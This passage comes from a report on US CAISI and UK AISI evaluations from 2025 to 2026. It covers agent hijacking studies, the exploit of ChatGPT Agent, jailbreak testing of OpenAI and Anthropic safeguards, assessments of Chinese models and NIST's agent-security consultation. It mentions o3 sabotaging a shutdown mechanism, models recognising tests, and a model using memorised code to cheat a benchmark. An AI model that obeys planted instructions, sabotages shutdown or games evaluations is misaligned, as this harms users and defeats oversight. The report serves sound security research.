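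Meyer also thought the institute no longer seemed to focus on the danger of AI escaping human control. But Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to understanding these risks. The British government therefore kept loss of control in its institute's public remit, whereas Lutnick's statement left it out.

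### The agent hijacking study

On 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office, US AISI published the most influential American technical work of the year, a study of how easily an attacker can hijack an AI agent. The current version, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, carries the centre's later name, CAISI. NIST cited the study a year later when it asked the public for information on agent security (Federal Register (2026)).

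The testers used AgentDojo, free software from researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings where people might use an agent: an office suite, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task from its user and then comes across data containing an attacker's instructions. The attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agents ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks.

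US AISI first fixed faults in the software and added more serious tasks for an attacker to try to make the agent do. One was to download and run an untrusted program on a virtual computer that stood in for the user's own. Others were to send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or to send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often carried out these tasks too. US AISI published the improved software so that other testers could use it.

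### Why the success rate rose

Sonnet resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor had, but a real attacker can study a new model and look for its particular weaknesses. US AISI therefore worked with specialists from the British institute to devise new attacks on Sonnet. They developed these on a random sample of the user tasks in the simulated office, then measured the results on different tasks to check that the attacks worked beyond the examples used to design them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest old one.

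The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the testers had designed them only for the office. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the system a victim uses. A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks can mean either that the model is secure or that nobody has seriously tried to attack it yet.

A model's output varies, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. Across five attacker tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 per cent after one attempt to 80 per cent after 25.

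The size of this increase suggests that some attacks were much more likely to work than others. If an attack has a chance *p* of working each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of working at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* had been 57 per cent for every attack, each would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 attempts. The average reached only 80 per cent, so the agent must have resisted some attacks nearly every time. Repetition makes the most difference for attacks that seldom work. An attack with a 5 per cent chance per attempt would usually fail if tested once, but it has a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts.

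Whether one attempt or 25 is the fairer measure depends on the attacker's situation. Sending another email takes almost no effort, but a series of strange messages may alert the victim or a security team.

The 57 per cent average also gave equal weight to tasks that differed greatly in harm. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to run a malicious program, which could give the attacker a way into the user's computer. The malicious program task had a high success rate, while a more complicated task involving stolen files and a ransom demand succeeded less often. US AISI therefore recommended reporting each task separately.

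The study tested one model in simulated settings and left tests of available defences to future work, so its percentages do not predict how often attacks on real users would succeed. But the results show that the choice of attacks and the number of attempts can change a security score enough to reverse the conclusion drawn from it.

### How CAISI broke into ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI applied similar methods to a commercial product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The agent carries out tasks for a user on a remote computer, including on websites where the user has logged in. OpenAI gave CAISI staff early access so they could learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version.

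CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. CAISI then combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent and got past those protections about half the time. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's staff used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

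CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This is the clearest early case of a government test changing an AI product. After the joint tests of Sonnet and o1 in 2024, outsiders could not tell whether either company had changed anything. In this case, OpenAI itself described the flaw, its possible consequences and how long the fix took.

OpenAI could act so fast partly because the product runs on the company's own systems, where a repair reaches every user at once. Stopping models from obeying planted instructions in general is much harder. In early 2026, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported that all 13 frontier models tested in a public competition failed at least once. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents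 based on the models.

The models differed sharply in how often attacks on them succeeded, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too, but not the other way round. A tester with little time may therefore learn most by attacking the most resistant model first and trying the successful attacks on the rest.

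### Repairs to safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI published its account on 12 September 2025, and Anthropic published a similar one the same day. Both companies also described longer work on their safeguards against misuse.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the defences and UK AISI attacked them again, and the two teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the flaws had allowed harmful material to pass in or out unscreened. OpenAI responded by repairing parts of the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, and retraining some of its classifiers, the models that screen conversations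 for dangerous content.

By the end, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings. OpenAI expects that an ordinary attacker who set off that many warnings would lose their account before finishing the jailbreak.

Anthropic gave both governments early versions of its classifiers, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described several ways the testers got around them. Anthropic patched one group of weaknesses that involved hidden instructions, and improved its detection of requests disguised by codes or altered characters. One universal jailbreak exposed a deeper fault, so the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. It did not say how long any of these repairs took.

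The testers had much better access than in 2024. Both companies supplied versions of their models without the usual safeguards, prototypes of new defences and internal policy documents. Anthropic let testers see its classifiers' scores for each attempt, so they could tell whether a blocked attack had come close to working. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of its monitoring models and turned off its system for banning accounts. Few criminals would have this access, and without it some of these flaws would have been much harder to find, but the companies could repair them before anyone else found them.

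Most of the evidence for these improvements comes from the companies, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. Neither company published success rates for before and after the repairs. The governments confirmed the collaboration in short notices. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to the companies' accounts and presented the work as part of the Action Plan's task of protecting American developers. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* did the same and credited the access it had received.

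The companies also had good reason to make the repairs, since a more secure product is easier to sell and none of the fixes they described required them to give up or delay a model. They still decided whether to give testers access. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without first giving it to the British institute, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

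## September 2025 to August 2026: public assessments of Chinese models

CAISI's fullest public reports are about Chinese models. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the weights of their main models, so CAISI can test them without an agreement and publish the results. American companies give CAISI access under agreements that provide for sharing results confidentially. Assessing foreign systems is also part of CAISI's job under Lutnick's statement and the AI Action Plan.

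Most of these reports come out weeks after a model's release, too late to keep a dangerous model off the market. Buyers and officials can still learn from them how capable the model is, how far it trails American ones, and what might go wrong if they use it.

### The DeepSeek assessment of September 2025

CAISI published its first assessment on 30 September 2025. It covered three DeepSeek models (R1, an update to R1 named R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4 were closed, while OpenAI's gpt-oss had open weights. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

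The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering. In December CAISI added a model from Moonshot AI to the comparison, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* lists the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
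| Hacking (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Hacking (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Knowledge in several languages (MMMLU) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
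| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

Lutnick said the report showed "DeepSeek trailing far behind". This fairly describes the hacking scores, but V3.1 was only about one point behind the best American model on general knowledge, and it beat Opus 4 in science and on both mathematics tests. Among models that anyone could download, V3.1 outscored gpt-oss on everything except hacking. A company that wanted to run a model on its own computers therefore had a closer choice than Lutnick's statement suggested.

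### Cost, security and political content

CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 to reach similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5 mini. The security news site iHLS noted that this comparison matched models by performance rather than size. That is reasonable for a buyer, who cares about the cost of a finished task.

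CAISI also tested the security of agents built on each model, much as it had in its hijacking study of January 2025. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to obey planted instructions than those based on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. The ratio could reflect either a low or a high rate of hijacking. If American agents obeyed 1 per cent of the time, the DeepSeek agents would have obeyed about 12 per cent of the time, but if American agents obeyed 5 per cent of the time, the DeepSeek figure would be about 60 per cent.

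In tests of misuse, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This difference matters most to companies that build public chatbots on DeepSeek and need them to refuse such requests. Stronger refusals would do less to stop a skilled attacker, who can download the weights and remove the refusals through further training or direct editing.

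CAISI tested for political censorship by asking 190 questions about Chinese history and politics and checking the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that match the Chinese Communist Party's positions. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that the slant remained when users ran the models on their own machines. It therefore came from training and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. Because every question was about China, the test could not show whether American models have a similar slant on the United States.

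In the December evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, and it was largely uncensored in Spanish and Arabic. These figures are not comparable with the September results because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The report covered only capability and cost, with no tests of hijacking, misuse or censorship.

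CAISI used nine benchmarks. It considered two of them free of contamination, meaning that the models were unlikely to have seen the tasks in training. One was PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a working program in another programming language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. The table gives the scores on six of the nine as percentages.

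| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |

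V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on the first three tests and by 3 to 7 on the others. The eight-month estimate therefore depends heavily on a few hard benchmarks, and outsiders can't fully check two of them.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI adapted item response theory, a method education researchers developed for exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the full table of right and wrong answers, whereas a plain average gives easy and hard questions equal weight. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions.

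In the version CAISI uses, each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. It then converts the abilities to a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a given task by ten.

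V4 Pro's rating was 800 and GPT-5.5's was 1260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any task should be about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 61 per cent chance.

CAISI converts points to months by plotting the ratings against release dates and finding when American models had reached the Chinese model's level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier. CAISI also fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, defined here as those rated higher than every earlier model from the same country.

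### What the lag estimate assumes

The margin of error on V4 Pro's rating was 28 points either way. If American models gained about 460 points in eight months, 28 points equals only about two weeks of progress. The margin covers only the statistical error in fitting the ratings, though, and the choice of benchmarks could easily shift the result by much more.

One reason is that the method gives each model a single overall ability, which assumes that a model better at one kind of task is better at all of them by the same factor. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test but was 33 points behind it on Cybench, so a single lag can't describe it well.

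The estimated lag also depends on how CAISI weighted its subject areas. It gave all five equal weight, so abstract reasoning, where it tested V4 Pro on one benchmark, counted as much as mathematics, where it used three. V4 Pro did badly on the abstract puzzles and very well in mathematics. A buyer who needs a model for engineering calculations could reasonably give mathematics more weight and get a shorter lag.

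The dates are also public release dates. Companies in either country may test a finished model privately for months before releasing it, so the lag between American and Chinese releases may be longer or shorter than the lag between their laboratories.

But other estimates were close to CAISI's. DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 about three to six months behind the frontier, and other estimates gave the United States a lead of roughly seven months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's data made V4 Pro look about as capable as American models only two months old. DeepSeek's paper stated a larger gap than that, so DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed less than CAISI's comparison implied.

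### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company that Tsinghua University researchers founded in 2019 as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed a 21-page assessment three weeks later. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall ability and to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in hacking. This suggests a lag of about six months overall and four months in hacking.

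The scores don't support the conclusion that China had gained two months on the United States since April. On the eight benchmarks with results for both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two models were within three points of each other on seven, and GLM-5.2 led by about seven points on the eighth, a hacking test. Part of the apparent gain probably comes from changes to CAISI's set of benchmarks. CAISI had dropped the abstract puzzles, which had counted against V4 Pro, and added a new hacking benchmark.

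The new benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model a vulnerable version of the software that runs web programs in Chrome, and the patch for the flaw. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the available credit, against 41 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 57 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A four-month lag can therefore correspond to a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly.

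GLM-5.2 did much better on security than DeepSeek's models had the year before. CAISI chose the best of 31 public hijacking attacks for each task and route, and none worked. It then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models.

GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on whether the request stated a malicious purpose. CAISI wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, it built attacks and never refused. An attacker who leaves out the malicious purpose would therefore have little trouble getting it to build attacks. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail,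 though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for hacking ability and published the results a week after the model's release, before its weights were due to be released. They could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Earlier that month NIST had scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent, so differences of a few points may not be meaningful.

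The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. The network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the one success shows a danger to small, poorly defended networks rather than to well-guarded ones. Because the institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, they gave the estimate a wider margin of error.

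GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai's model description, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the gains to further training of the model underlying GLM-5.2. It also says that hacking ability grew faster than the company expected and more than doubled on tests of exploiting flaws.

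CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) noted this finding in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. In their own tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

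Testers that do not sell American models also found a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice GLM-5.2's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3 with closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found a lag of six to seven months. UK AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from an earlier estimate of six to ten months.

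### Are the comparisons fair?

The choice of American comparison models can decide the result, especially for cost. In the V4 Pro report, CAISI said it excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text by which companies bill. This left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more.

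This calculation still leaves out some of what a buyer would pay. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, but customers pay for failed attempts too. It also used DeepSeek's own prices, which don't apply to a company that runs the model on its own servers to keep its data out of China.

CAISI's use of private benchmarks is harder to judge. The case for them is strong, because developers train on public material and a model may remember the answers. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) that memorised code helped in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, and Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models.

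But outsiders can't check whether a secret test is fair. CAISI answered part of this objection by committing to its set of benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public science test to show that it was running the model properly.

Memorised answers may not explain V4 Pro's weak results on private tests. It did just as badly relative to GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from challenges on a public hacking platform. GPT-5.4 mini also did well on the public science and mathematics tests and poorly on PortBench. Smaller or older models may struggle with long, difficult tasks, whichever country they come from.

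Another objection is that CAISI's security and safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 compared complete American products with a bare Chinese model. CAISI ran the American models with all their public protections on, including separate filters that screen conversations. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and did not test Z.ai's own online service, which may have extra filters. CAISI acknowledged that the online services might give different results, and explained that its set-up matched what a company would get by running the model itself. That is a good reason for the set-up if the reader is such a company, but the results are of little use to customers of Z.ai's website.

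For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters so that refusals would not lower their scores. It also used Z.ai's recommended settings and the company's special prompt for mathematics, without which scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent.

### A tester with a national interest

The office that evaluates Chinese models is also supposed to promote American AI and secure American dominance of international standards. Lutnick used the first DeepSeek report to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", a conclusion that also suits American companies that sell models. The office could mislead readers without falsifying any score, by choosing what to test and which results to put first. The 2025 announcement listed DeepSeek's higher cost among its main findings but did not mention that V3.1 beat the American open-weight model on most benchmarks.

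The later reports are evidence against systematic bias. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American rival and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried, and it listed both results among its key findings. UK AISI shared responsibility for the Kimi K3 results. The lag estimates from Epoch AI and UK AISI are also close to CAISI's, although neither organization has a mandate to promote American industry.

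The remaining imbalance is in what CAISI publishes. Its reports describe in detail how easily testers broke a Chinese model's safeguards, but include American models mainly for comparison. Someone who read only these reports would learn much more about the weaknesses of GLM-5.2 than about those of GPT-5.5, even though far more Americans may depend on GPT-5.5.

### What buyers and agencies did

NIST's reports do not name any buyer or agency that dropped a Chinese model because of CAISI's findings. The figures on use mostly show growth, with downloads of DeepSeek models rising by nearly 1,000 per cent between January 2025 and the first report. Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1, but CAISI published its evaluation after that month.

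By June 2026, cheap Chinese models were drawing customers across the United States, and Microsoft was considering offering them on its platforms, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers more than 400. Axios reported that Hugging Face, the platform from which CAISI downloads Chinese models, had used GLM-5.2 after a security breach. The reports may still have had an effect, since use of Chinese models might have grown even faster without them.

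Federal purchasing is a more direct route. CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, to help evaluate models during procurement for USAi, a federal AI platform. NIST announced the agreement in general terms and did not say that any model had failed an evaluation or that an agency had rejected one.

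## January to March 2026: how requests for information feed into standards

CAISI's hijacking tests had shown that attackers can turn AI agents against their users. Before writing guidance on securing agents, NIST asked the public for evidence and advice. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) appeared on 8 January in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices.

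### From a notice to a standard

A full consultation on voluntary guidance runs roughly as follows:

1. NIST publishes a notice in the Federal Register with numbered questions and a deadline.
2. Anyone may send answers to the docket, the public online file for that notice.
3. Staff read the answers and sometimes publish an analysis of them.
4. NIST may hold workshops on questions that need discussion.
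5. Staff write a draft and invite comments on it, sometimes more than once.
6. NIST revises the draft and publishes a final text.
7. A private standards body may use the text as the starting point for a consensus standard, which its members negotiate and can change.

NIST may skip steps, change their order or stop after any of them. It also has no legal duty to answer the comments, unlike an agency writing a binding rule.

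For example, if an agency proposed a rule requiring developers to disclose every component of an AI agent, and companies objected that this would help attackers, the agency would have to respond. NIST could recommend the same disclosures in a voluntary guideline without mentioning the objection. In the January notice, NIST promised to consider all relevant, timely comments, but it did not promise to reply to them.

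### What NIST asked about agents

The public had 60 days to respond, until 9 March. NIST accepted comments only through the government's online portal and said it would post them without redaction, so a company that had suffered an attack had good reason to leave out the details. CAISI can learn those details through its confidential agreements with developers, but outsiders then can't check what developers told it.

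NIST defined an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools to act with. It asked for comments on systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, for example by sending a payment or deleting a file. It did not want general advice on chatbots or comments on criminals who use agents to attack others.

The notice covered three sources of risk. Attackers may feed a model malicious data during training or use. Someone may have hidden a backdoor in the model. A model that nobody has tampered with may also do damage, for instance by pursuing a goal its users did not intend. Lutnick's mission statement for CAISI had not mentioned models that evade human control, but the notice's wording about untampered models let commenters raise the subject.

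NIST asked 24 questions under five headings:

- threats: how the dangers differ from those of ordinary software, how they are changing, whether they discourage people from using agents, and what happens when several agents work together;
- security practices: which controls work, how mature they are, and how widely companies follow existing cybersecurity guidelines;
- assessment: how to find weaknesses during development and detect incidents afterwards, and what information model developers should pass on to companies that build agents;
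- deployment: how to limit what an agent can reach, monitor it, and undo its unwanted actions;
- other matters: where government help and research are most needed, and what other countries and other fields can teach.

It marked nine of the questions as priorities for people with little time.

### What most commenters agreed on

The Technology Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, reviewed the docket in June. Its review, *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), reports more than 80 substantive comments. The filings it lists have docket numbers as high as 535, which suggests that several hundred submissions arrived.

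Commenters most often asked NIST to extend its existing guidance to agents instead of creating a new framework. Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi all asked for this. Many commenters also wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity, so that a company can see which agent did what and quickly cancel an agent's access.

Commenters ranked indirect prompt injection, the planted-instruction attack that CAISI had tested, as the greatest threat. Two research organisations cited studies in which attackers who adapted to a model's defences got past them more than 90 per cent of the time. Several companies therefore argued that a model's refusals are not enough and that at least one fixed control should operate outside the model. For example, a payment system might reject any transfer above $1,000, even if a planted instruction has caused the agent to request it.

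### Reliability without an attacker

Most commenters concentrated on attackers, but a group of Princeton University researchers argued that agents can be a security risk simply because they are unreliable. Their *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) drew on tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs.

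The researchers measured four properties. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is how well it handles faults or a reworded request, and predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail. Safety is how often it breaks set limits and how bad the results are. An airline's agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical cases would fail on consistency, even though nobody has attacked it and it has no hidden goal.

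Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. Larger models were sometimes less consistent, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. The researchers estimated that agents working unsupervised in critical infrastructure would need to succeed between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent of the time. At 1,000 tasks a day, an agent with 90 per cent reliability fails 100 times a day, one with 99.9 per cent fails once a day, and one with 99.999 per cent fails about once every 100 days.

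Testing for such levels of reliability takes many runs. If an agent fails independently with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 0.1 per cent, that chance falls below 5 per cent only after about 3,000 runs, so a tester needs that many runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the agent is 99.9 per cent reliable. For 99.999 per cent reliability, the number is about 300,000. The Princeton team ran each task five times, which is enough to reveal inconsistency but far too few to certify an agent for use in a power station.

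The researchers asked NIST to standardise tests that repeat tasks and vary their wording. Developers were open to the idea. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit that the leading AI companies support, also asked for repeatable measures of reliability. Its letter links to the Princeton study.

### Where the answers conflict

The sharpest disagreements were between the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group concerned with large-scale risks from AI, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology firms.

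One dispute was over who should judge whether an agent is secure. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Mallah (2026) argued in *NIST RFI Response* that self-assessment is not enough and that people with no commercial interest in an agent should identify its risks. CCIA (2026) wanted the government to define the safety outcomes it requires and leave the methods to industry, as aviation regulators have begun to do. The two positions are partly compatible, since an independent assessor could check whether a company had achieved a required outcome. But CCIA also argued that voluntary frameworks and consumer protection law already provide a baseline, and opposed new laws that would overlap with them. The Frontier Model Forum asked CAISI to develop rigorous evaluations but did not say who should run them.

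Mallah and CCIA also differed on disclosure. Mallah proposed a mandatory "AI Bill of Materials" listing an agent's model, software, tools and other components, along with their origins and known vulnerabilities. CCIA agreed that companies need clear documentation of the models they build on, but warned that mandatory public disclosure could help attackers find weaknesses. That objection applies most to publishing unfixed flaws, and much less to confidential disclosure to customers and regulators, the readers Mallah mainly had in mind. NIST had asked in the notice how companies could keep such disclosures secure.

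Commenters also disagreed about using one AI model to supervise another. Mallah wanted fixed controls to come first and accepted AI supervision only as a supplement, because an agent capable of deceiving people might also deceive its AI supervisor. CCIA and the Frontier Model Forum wanted fixed controls and AI-based defences to work together. CCIA compared fixed controls to a car's seatbelts and brakes, and AI-based defences to a driver who notices hazards. Fixed rules are hard to fool but crude. A rule that blocks all email to outside addresses would stop an agent from leaking files, but it would also stop it from answering customers. A useful agent will often need some defence that exercises judgement, so it matters how much damage the agent can do when that defence fails.

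The two groups also disagreed about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026. Mallah reported that agents there had created a religion, hired people and produced malicious software, and took this as evidence that groups of agents can behave in ways no designer intended. Responding to similar claims in the press, CCIA said the systems were reproducing patterns from their training data and had no independent agency. It did accept that Moltbook had revealed real security faults, such as exposed access keys. Whether an agent has a goal of its own makes little difference to the victim of its malicious software, but it matters more to testers, who have to decide whether to look for careless system design or for agents that hide their intentions.

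Mallah thought they should look for both. He cited a Palisade Research test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. He also recommended long periods of covert observation, because some models can recognise when they are being tested. Palisade's result shows that the behaviour is possible, but a structured test cannot show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

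Individual developers mostly gave narrower answers. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft argued that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that causes harm while using access its owner gave it.

### What came of the comments

When it announced the request, NIST (2026) said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines on agent security and CAISI's own evaluations. The first text clearly based on the answers is NIST AI 800-5, a staff summary from May 2026. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that security concerns hold back their adoption, and that ordinary cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters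 wanted the government to advise on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

The AI Agent Standards Initiative launched too early to be mainly a result of the request, though it looks like one. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reported the launch on 18 February, almost three weeks before comments closed. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, is the private organisation that coordinates US standards.

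The initiative has three parts. NIST helps industry develop standards for agents and supports American leadership in international standards bodies. It encourages communities of developers to build and maintain open-source protocols, the shared rules by which agents communicate with each other and with other software. It also funds or conducts research on agent security and identity. To support the standards work, NIST holds technical meetings and analyses gaps in existing standards, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

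The influence of comments is hard to trace. For example, many commenters asked NIST to work on agent identity, and NIST is doing so, but it had chosen the subject before the comment deadline. The comments may still affect which identity system NIST favours.

Several other texts appeared around the same time or dealt with related subjects. The table shows what is known about the input to each.

| Text or programme | Date | Input | Link to the agent comments |
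|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | NIST launched it before comments closed | Cannot rest on the full record |
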